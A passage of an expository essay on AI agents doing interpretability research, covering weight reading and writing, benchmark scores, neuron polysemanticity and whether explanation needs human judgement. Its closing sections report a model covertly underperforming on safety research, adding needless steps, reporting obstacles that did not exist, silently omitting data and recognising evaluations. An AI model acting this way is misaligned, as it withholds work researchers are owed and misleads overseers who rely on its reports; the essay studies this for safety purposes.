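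Opus had the same difficulty with less familiar data. It mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs, and applied the label "frog" to an output whose main feature responds most to trees. When Ahmed shuffled all the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, though with less confidence.

These are mostly single runs, and they involve Opus, not Astra. Asking for class names is also demanding, since the weights don't contain names such as "truck" for the outputs. But Kundu found a similar pattern with repeated runs. Opus answered "English" in all 15 attempts to name the language of the small text models, although five attempts involved Python code and five involved Japanese written in Latin letters. For the Python model, Opus measured a vocabulary of about the right size for code but explained this evidence away.

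Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, takes a more favourable view. In a comment that Goworek and colleagues cite, Nanda describes Astra as "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research" and sees nothing spooky in it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University thinks the ability probably emerged because Astra's training included similar experiments that people had done earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

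Ahmed's account fits the experiments in which a model reads numbers without tools and guesses what the network was trained on. Nanda's fits the search for copying heads, where the model chose a suitable method, carried it out in code and got an answer that measurements confirmed. Neither account requires the model to have a special sense for weights. Nanda's matters more to the dispute over automation, because it describes old-style interpretability research, which sceptics expected people to keep doing.

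### WeightBench

A model with unlimited forward passes could find a good edit by trial and error without understanding anything. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, therefore built 42 tasks in which a program counts every forward pass and flags attempts to get around the limit. The score for a task is

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit) × (1 − 0.1 × compute).

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, damage is the loss on unrelated abilities, and the last two terms are penalties for the size of the edit and the share of the compute budget used. Suppose an edit achieves 60% of the possible improvement, lowers unrelated abilities by 10%, has an edit penalty of 0.5 and uses the whole compute budget. It scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.41.

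| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing networks | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, so its repair score is not directly comparable. Both models read and write weights well, mostly on small networks, but no model's repairs to language models came close to matching repairs fitted with gradients.

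The Claude models did about as well as random guessing at recognising impossible edits. This weakness matters for interpretability because the task requires some understanding of what the network contains. An edit can remove a loop that hides an ability, as with Qwen, but a small edit can't add knowledge that the network never learned.

The scores are provisional because Marasini and colleagues ran each task only once or twice per model, and flagged runs count as zero until a person reviews them. Flagging affected 11 of Opus's 77 runs. For half the tasks, the reference solution used information that the agents did not have, so a low score on those tasks may mean that the weights alone are not enough to solve them.

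### From late 2025 to September 2026

The ability to write weights developed within a year. Goworek and colleagues asked successive models for a Breakout player, first as a Python program and then as a network:

| Model | Released | Score of program | Score of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
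| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

Opus 5.5's average understates the quality of its networks because two of its three attempts ran out of tokens before it wrote any weights and were scored as zero. The third scored 336. In July, Opus 5 could already write an excellent program but could not translate it into weights, a step that was new in September.

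Language models improved at reading network weights before they improved at writing them. Opus 4.5 answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, regardless of which game each one played. By July, Opus 5 got 28 of 29 answers right. GPT-5.6 Sol could translate Astra's Breakout network into Python without an error, although it could not write a strong one itself.

The Turing team suspects that the gains came from further training of existing models rather than from new base models. The companies don't publish these details, but a new base model often divides text into tokens differently. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra produced identical token counts on twelve test texts, and the three most recent Opus models that the team compared also matched one another. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks is one plausible cause of the gains, since it rewards a model for breaking a long problem into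 parts and assembling them correctly. The MIT team has published its networks and logs, and future models may learn from them, so later tests will need new networks.

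## Researchers directing agents: the neurons Cammarata reinterpreted

The experiments on reading weights tested what a language model could work out with little help. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, instead supplied the ideas about what neurons do himself and used AI tools to help him examine more neurons. He published the results on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main job and that researchers, himself included, misread the best-known counterexamples. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits without first training a substitute such as a sparse autoencoder.

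### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014. Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, in a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

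The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to both cats and cars was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. If that were right, there would be no reason to look for something cats and cars have in common.

Cammarata went back to a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times and asked what single thing they might all show. Within seconds he saw a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle.

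If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to other pointed things and ignore animals and objects that are round. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does respond to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* specifies the corner of the pool table and adds the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that V-shaped flames also activate the neuron and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

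This is good evidence for the V, because nobody who thought of the neuron as a mixture of cats and cars would have expected it to respond to a pool table. The evidence would be stronger if Cammarata had picked the images before seeing how the neuron responded to them. The V also explains the response to cat legs less obviously than the responses to faces and cars.

On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. That is a more modest claim than calling it a V detector. Later layers might use the neuron as a sign of a V shape or as a sign that the image contains either a cat or a car, and the test images can't show which. Finding out would require analyzing the circuit the neuron belongs to.

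Cammarata did look at connections in another famous case, a circuit he and Olah found in 2019 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as superposition and assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from the combination of neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

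### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends from its original concept to related ones, and then from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

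The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones instead had neurons for coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars.

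The improvements were ordinary architectural changes that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In networks of the same size, trained on the same data, they raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to between 99% and 100%. This is probably the best evidence in the essay, since the networks compared differ only in these changes. But it still relies on a judgement of what is "easily interpretable", and an image classifier has to represent much less than a language model does.

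The language examples show how easily a person can mistake an unfamiliar pattern for a mixture. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes an account of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led to "pr".

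Someone who expects a common theme may find one whether or not the network uses it. Another of Cammarata's neurons tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. That could be one concept, or several that a sentence can join. A useful control would mix the passages that activate two unrelated neurons and count how often the same judge finds a single theme in them. If that happened often, finding a theme in a real neuron's passages would be weak evidence that the network uses it.

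### Three percentages and what they count

The numbers that spread most widely come from different measurements:

| Share | Network | Units | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

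The first figure comes from the OpenAI project that Cammarata started, in which GPT-4 labelled neurons. It is higher than the share of neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, which was one in 300, because it uses a less strict measure.

The first two figures are for the same network, so the neurons themselves can't have changed between 2023 and 2026. The increase must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. In 2023 a neuron with a single meaning could fail because GPT-4 wrote a poor label for it, so the 1.7% partly measured GPT-4's ability to write labels. Sampling error matters much less, since with a sample of 500 neurons the margin of error around 70% is about 4 percentage points.

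The third figure counts poles. In recent models such as Qwen, a neuron calculates two numbers from its input, g and u, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

SiLU(g) is almost equal to g when g is well above zero and close to 0 when g is well below zero. So g acts as a gate, and when the gate is open, u determines the activation's sign. With g = 4, a u of 2 gives about 7.9 and a u of −2 gives about −7.9. With g = −4, the same two values of u give only about −0.14 and 0.14.

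A pole is one end of this range, positive or negative. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the network's activity, so its two poles push later layers in opposite directions. A neuron could respond to one topic at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole, and each pole would still count as having a single function. Even the share of neurons in which both poles pass would be below 90%. If the poles failed independently, it would be 81% (0.9 × 0.9). GPT-2's neurons use an older formula whose output hardly drops below zero, so in practice they have only one pole.

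Mowshowitz therefore rejects the popular summary that interpretability jumped from 1.7% to 90%. The network, the unit and the standard all changed between the two figures.

Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He describes the audits as preliminary and warns that the shares depend on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. In small samples he had studied more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He says he kept a headline number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

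### Who did the thinking

Cammarata reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron himself. According to Head Topics, he told MIT Technology Review that it took about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. He also contributed the idea of recursive generalisation, which goes back to a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper he had worked on. When a neuron makes no sense at first, his rule of thumb is to describe it without using groups of nouns. "Cats and cars" breaks this rule, and trying to follow it leads towards a description of shape or pose. Cammarata counts more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

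It is less clear how much of the work AI did. AI tools helped with the 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata recommends that researchers "run experiments at agentic scale to test explanations". But where he gives the Qwen3-32B figures, he doesn't say how many verdicts came from software and how many from people.

Cammarata does give an example of a tool wrongly reporting that a neuron for the Titanic had unrelated jobs. In many of the cases that seemed unrelated, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata reports that such "unrelated jobs" almost always turn out to be errors of this kind when someone examines them closely. This checking made neurons appear to have fewer unrelated jobs. A careful audit would also recheck the neurons that the tool had judged to have only one job, since it could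 miss a second job for the same reason.

This division of labour somewhat supports the view that people supply the concepts. But the people who knew the network best had missed the V for six years. Seeing it required only the right question about the images, without any experiment, and a researcher could have put that question to a vision-language model along with the same images. Asking a model now would prove little, because the answer is public.

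### Descriptions written by agents

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is clearer about what agents did. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published it on 10 November 2026. They studied another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and grouped each neuron's activity by its causes and effects instead of asking whether the texts that activate it share a theme. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

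This partly answers the worry about loose themes, because two uses of a neuron belong together if they involve similar connections, whether or not a reader sees a common theme in the words. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A Colorado neuron, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

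- A judge model used a description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the team put the predictions in place of the real values. When the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching it off.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

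The first result is the least informative. Random text rarely has anything to do with a particular neuron, so even a vague description could be enough to tell it apart from text that activates the neuron.

The second measure is much better than a correlation between real and predicted activations, because it weights errors by how much they harm the model. Suppose switching off a neuron raises the model's prediction error by 10 units, and the best possible replacement could remove 8 of them. A description at the reported average would remove 5.8. But like the correlation, this measure doesn't test what a description implies about the neuron's effect on the output.

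*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provides further support from outside Goodfire. It examines what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

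### The objections

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold, and considers it more important to know why things share a neuron. If a neuron means two or three things, he would treat it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network groups things it treats as similar. This is a reasonable way to study neurons, but it makes the headline figure less meaningful, because two researchers could agree on everything a neuron responds to and still disagree on whether it belongs to the 90%.

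Nanda's other objection is that researchers might understand some of what each neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. This would be a problem even if every neuron had one obvious meaning. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Accurate labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and most circuits involve more than two neurons.

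The companion paper's figures do not rule out such gaps. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's average prediction error on ordinary text rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. But a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts could depend on the weak activations without noticeably affecting the average.

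*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. This is compatible with the 90% figure, because a short description of a neuron's main job is only a small part of explaining what the network computes with it. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier.

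The essay contains an argument against this pessimism. Cammarata expects understanding to compound, as in a crossword, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. Understanding a whole network might then be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety, such as those behind deception. He calls the most ambitious version of this argument, that it might be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative". Before the essay appeared, Nanda's team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that they were shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe.

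Neurons do fairly well by that practical standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for safety tasks, based on the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activate them and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. None of these uses needs a complete account of the network, but an auditor who wanted to rule out a hidden behaviour would still face Nanda's second objection.

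## Does understanding a mechanism require human judgement?

Cammarata's reading of the cat-and-car neuron seems to support a common view, that interpretability needs people who can choose the right way to look at the evidence. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. Explaining a mechanism means choosing which variables to describe and in how much detail.
2. The data don't settle that choice.
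3. No automatic score measures well whether someone has chosen well.
4. Current language models fall back on concepts they already know.

If all four claims are true, people have to make the choice. This argument is a reconstruction, since researchers usually defend one or two of the claims at a time, and some would reject the conclusion. Anthropic comes close to this conclusion in a post about a team of Claude agents that do alignment research, where it recommends giving agents the well-specified problems so that people have time for the "vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment".

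### Choosing what to describe

Few people dispute that explanation involves choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) follows the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. It treats how to divide a network into parts as a core open problem, citing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than 15 organisations. Neurons, transcoder features and attention heads are competing candidates for these parts, and the Dallas circuit looks different depending on which is used.

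An explanation can also take forms other than a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions work from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Researchers grouped a network's internal activity into a few states and described the network as a machine that moves between them. That description may be better for predicting the next output, but anyone repairing the network also needs to know which parts to change.

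None of this shows that a person has to choose. *ADAG*'s clustering algorithm already sorts neurons into groups, although people chose its criteria. The argument therefore depends on the other three premises.

### Two circuits in one network

Several explanations can fit the same behaviour perfectly, even in a tiny network. XOR is the task of saying whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. Take an invented network with four units:

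| A | B | h₁: at least one on | h₂: both on | h₃: only A on | h₄: only B on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network calculates

score = ½ × (h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄)

and answers "yes" if the score is above ¼. One researcher removes h₃ and h₄. The four scores become 0, ½, ½ and 0, so every answer is still right, and the researcher concludes that the network checks for at least one input and rules out the case with both. Another researcher removes h₁ and h₂ instead, gets the same four scores, and concludes that the network looks for each acceptable case separately. Their circuits have no unit in common.

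Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that this happens in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, tested every possible circuit in it, and found 85 that got every answer right. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. This is often ambiguous. For example, a unit whose activations on the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2 could be an OR gate or an AND gate, depending on whether the reader counts an activation of 1 as on or off. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, about 45,500 in total.

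The problem got worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

These counts make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm in different places, and many of the circuits may differ by only a unit or two. But no network in the size experiment had only one explanation of this kind.

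Something similar happens in language models. The Goodfire essay describes a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar", but removing 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs. Yavuz gave three smaller models similar two-step questions and overwrote 12 neurons with the values they take when the model is asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The models then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", on 28 of 32 questions. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

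Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer. A researcher who found only one of them might present it as the circuit. Such alternatives were more common when the model's initial confidence in its answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after looking at some of the results.

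### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Two circuits may each capture only part of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". The team ran ACDC on five Pythia models, using sequences whose words ranged from rare to common, and got 75 circuits.

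The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Those for rare words were larger, but connections that ACDC had found only with rare words also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also trained small networks that used different parts for two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. This makes it more believable that the copying circuits had no such difference, at least at the level of whole components.

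Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the inputs and got a much less reassuring result. Mahale repeated the search for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit with 15,840 combinations of settings, such as the search method, the contrasting prompts and the measure of success. About half of the combinations produced a circuit. Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mostly uses.

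Two analysts who each picked one of these combinations at random would produce different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit concentrated in early layers, and the next most common described a small one in late layers. Agreement between the circuits' behaviour was barely above chance, so the statements described different mechanisms. The choice of success measure had the most influence, but fixing it only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time.

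The statements are crude, and the study covers one old model and one task, but it is good evidence that the data alone don't determine the explanation. It also raises a problem for relying on human judgement to choose between explanations, because Mahale took every setting from a published implementation, so people had already judged all of these choices reasonable.

Experts disagree outside such experiments too. Mahale cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly right. The published label for a "previous-token" head in one circuit was wrong more often than right. Cammarata now thinks that much of his field, himself included, misread its best-known neurons. Experts also disagree about how important his correction is. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the essay's publication might be one of the most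 important days in the history of deep learning, and an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers mostly considered it "fine". The case for human judgement therefore has to show both that someone must choose and that people choose better than machines do.

### What an intervention can rule out

Experiments can settle some choices between explanations that seem to be matters of taste. In the XOR example, if the network used only h₁ and h₂, switching off h₃ and h₄ would leave the score at 1 when one input is on. The score falls to ½, so that claim is false. The same test rejects the rival claim that the network uses only h₃ and h₄. The remaining explanation is that the network does both calculations and adds the results. A program could have reached it without judging which account was more elegant.

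Yavuz provides a real example from a small Qwen model. Switching off 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to new questions, so by the usual standards these neurons were a circuit for recalling capitals. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the preference. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so they could not be what distinguished Paris from Stockholm. The model needed some constant signal from these neurons, which zeroing them had removed.

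A person had to think of that control, but an agent can now apply it to every group of neurons it finds, much as HyVE must run a test that its designers built into its loop.

Interventions don't always rule out all but one explanation. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where changing the network had the same effect as changing the algorithm. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. They compare such cases to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations with different basic quantities and identical predictions. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention anyone could carry out, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. Someone still has to know what the explanation is for to judge which is more convenient, but picking the less convenient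 one isn't a mistake about the network.

### Can a score replace the choice?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the claim about scores more generally. It argues that an agent can keep improving a number without learning which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question, or when to start again. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar distinction, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. An agent working overnight found improvements to a training setup that Karpathy had tuned by hand for months. He concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the work wherever an objective measure exists, but he thinks models are worse at anything "softer".

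The weaknesses of existing interpretability scores mostly support the claim that understanding a mechanism requires human judgement. Faithfulness scores can favour the wrong circuit, and labels as coarse as "digit 4" scored well on addition without explaining how the addition was done. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one.

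However, a better score could reward an explanation for predicting the effects of interventions that the explainer hasn't seen and penalize it for length. An explanation that merged "Dallas" and "Texas" would lose points because it couldn't predict what happens when someone changes only the state. One that listed every Texas feature separately would lose points for length, unless the differences between them affected some prediction. A person would have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies an extra detail. A repair team and a regulator might decide differently, but people would need to make that decision only once for each purpose, rather than for every circuit.

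### Familiar ideas and weak research judgement

The premise about familiar concepts has some direct support. In the experiments on reading weights, Astra called a new game "Frogger", and Ahmed attributes much of Astra's ability to expectations about well-known datasets. The AI company Prime Intellect saw a similar limit when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model without internet access. No agent produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, still did much better than the rest.

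Kirgis and colleagues ran a broader test of research ability. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one agent per question, and asked the papers' researchers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving unfamiliar inputs. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing.

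Both papers failed, and the reviewers gave them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, which both reviewers found similar to their own early ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

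The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over about 15 rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it mixed the fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The reviews are weak evidence that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

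The study can't give a failure rate, because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems, which makes it less likely that the problems came from one model or its software. The researchers couldn't agree whether to call the underlying fault a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting locked into an early conclusion. The term "human judgement" covers all three, but each would need a different remedy.

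*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a measurable target. The research group Epoch AI asked agents running on two models to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent method designed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed down training. Claude Fable 5 achieved essentially none.

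Newer models that already knew about SDPO still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of the method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Since knowing the idea wasn't enough, carrying it out and interpreting disappointing results are evidently difficult too.

Neither study asked agents to explain a circuit, a task in which an experiment often takes seconds and a wrong guess does little harm. Agents are also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The tasks they struggle with aren't always those that need the most judgement, since they succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models at scale. Longer, messier work remains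 hard even for the newest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

If interpreting results is as much of an obstacle as finding new ideas, a reliable check on explanations would help a great deal, just as an objective measure helped the agent that improved Karpathy's setup. Interpretability has no such check yet, so the argument probably depends more on the premise about scores than on the premise about concepts.

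### Explanations that only have to work

How much judgement an explanation needs also depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that having many valid explanations may not matter if each one lets people predict or control the network. The pragmatic programme of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind is based on a similar idea. The team thinks it can have a large impact without near-complete understanding, and considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise.

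Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" with those on prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference:

new activation = a − (a(test) − a(real user)).

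After researchers removed one concept from Sonnet, it seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the tests became informative again. Nobody had traced a circuit, and Nanda says ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing. The researchers needed only that concept and a way to check whether removing it worked.

Nanda also reports that sparse autoencoders are quite good at suggesting causes that researchers hadn't thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when people already know which concept they are looking for. An automatic tool can therefore help form hypotheses, the step that sceptics most want to reserve for people.

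Nanda wants objective tasks because researchers "fool" themselves so easily, but somebody still has to judge which tasks stand in well for problems that future systems will have. That judgement is about goals, and it comes up far less often than judgements about individual circuits. The DeepMind team expects agents to take over much of the labour-intensive work, though it isn't yet sure which parts.

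People may not need to follow an explanation if the aim is only to repair a network. A machine could find the fault and fix it, leaving people to check the network's behaviour. But some purposes require people to understand and believe the explanation. Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that puts a security hole into important monitoring code. Its developers would need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, and would need evidence that convinces outsiders before taking drastic action. Mahale notes that European law gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". An explanation that only another machine could follow would not satisfy that right, even if its predictions were accurate.

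### Trusting the interpreter

People who rely on a machine's explanation also have to trust the machine that produced it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes underperformed on safety research without disclosing it, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI's researchers had seen the model add unnecessary steps, abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026).

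To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation presented one version as safety research and the other as capabilities research, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, 2026). Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety versions and 16% in the capabilities versions. Excluding open refusals reduced the gap only from 6 percentage points to 5. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

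OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically holding back safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which is consistent with that explanation. The motive makes little difference to a researcher who mistakes a partial investigation for a complete one. In one case, a researcher asked Astra for data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission.

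Interpretability is especially exposed to this problem because so much of it is safety research. An agent might have doubts about the work that matters most, such as finding the features a model uses to recognise tests so that researchers can suppress them. The problem would also be hard to notice. Researchers can check a claim that a head copies names by silencing the head, but they have nothing to silence when an agent reports that it found no circuit for deception.

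Researchers could adapt OpenAI's paired tasks by giving an agent the same circuit twice, once described as safety research and once in neutral terms, and comparing the results. They could also mix in networks containing mechanisms they had planted. If the agent found 19 of 20 planted circuits, they would have some reason to believe its report that another network contains nothing similar, but not if it found only 8. A second agent from another developer would also help. One OpenAI researcher made no progress for days with Astra on a project about sabotage, then progressed rapidly after switching models. A complete log of the experiments, including abandoned ones, would let someone rerun the work, as MechEvalAgent does.

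These checks work only if the agent can't tell them from ordinary work, which is becoming harder to ensure. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.
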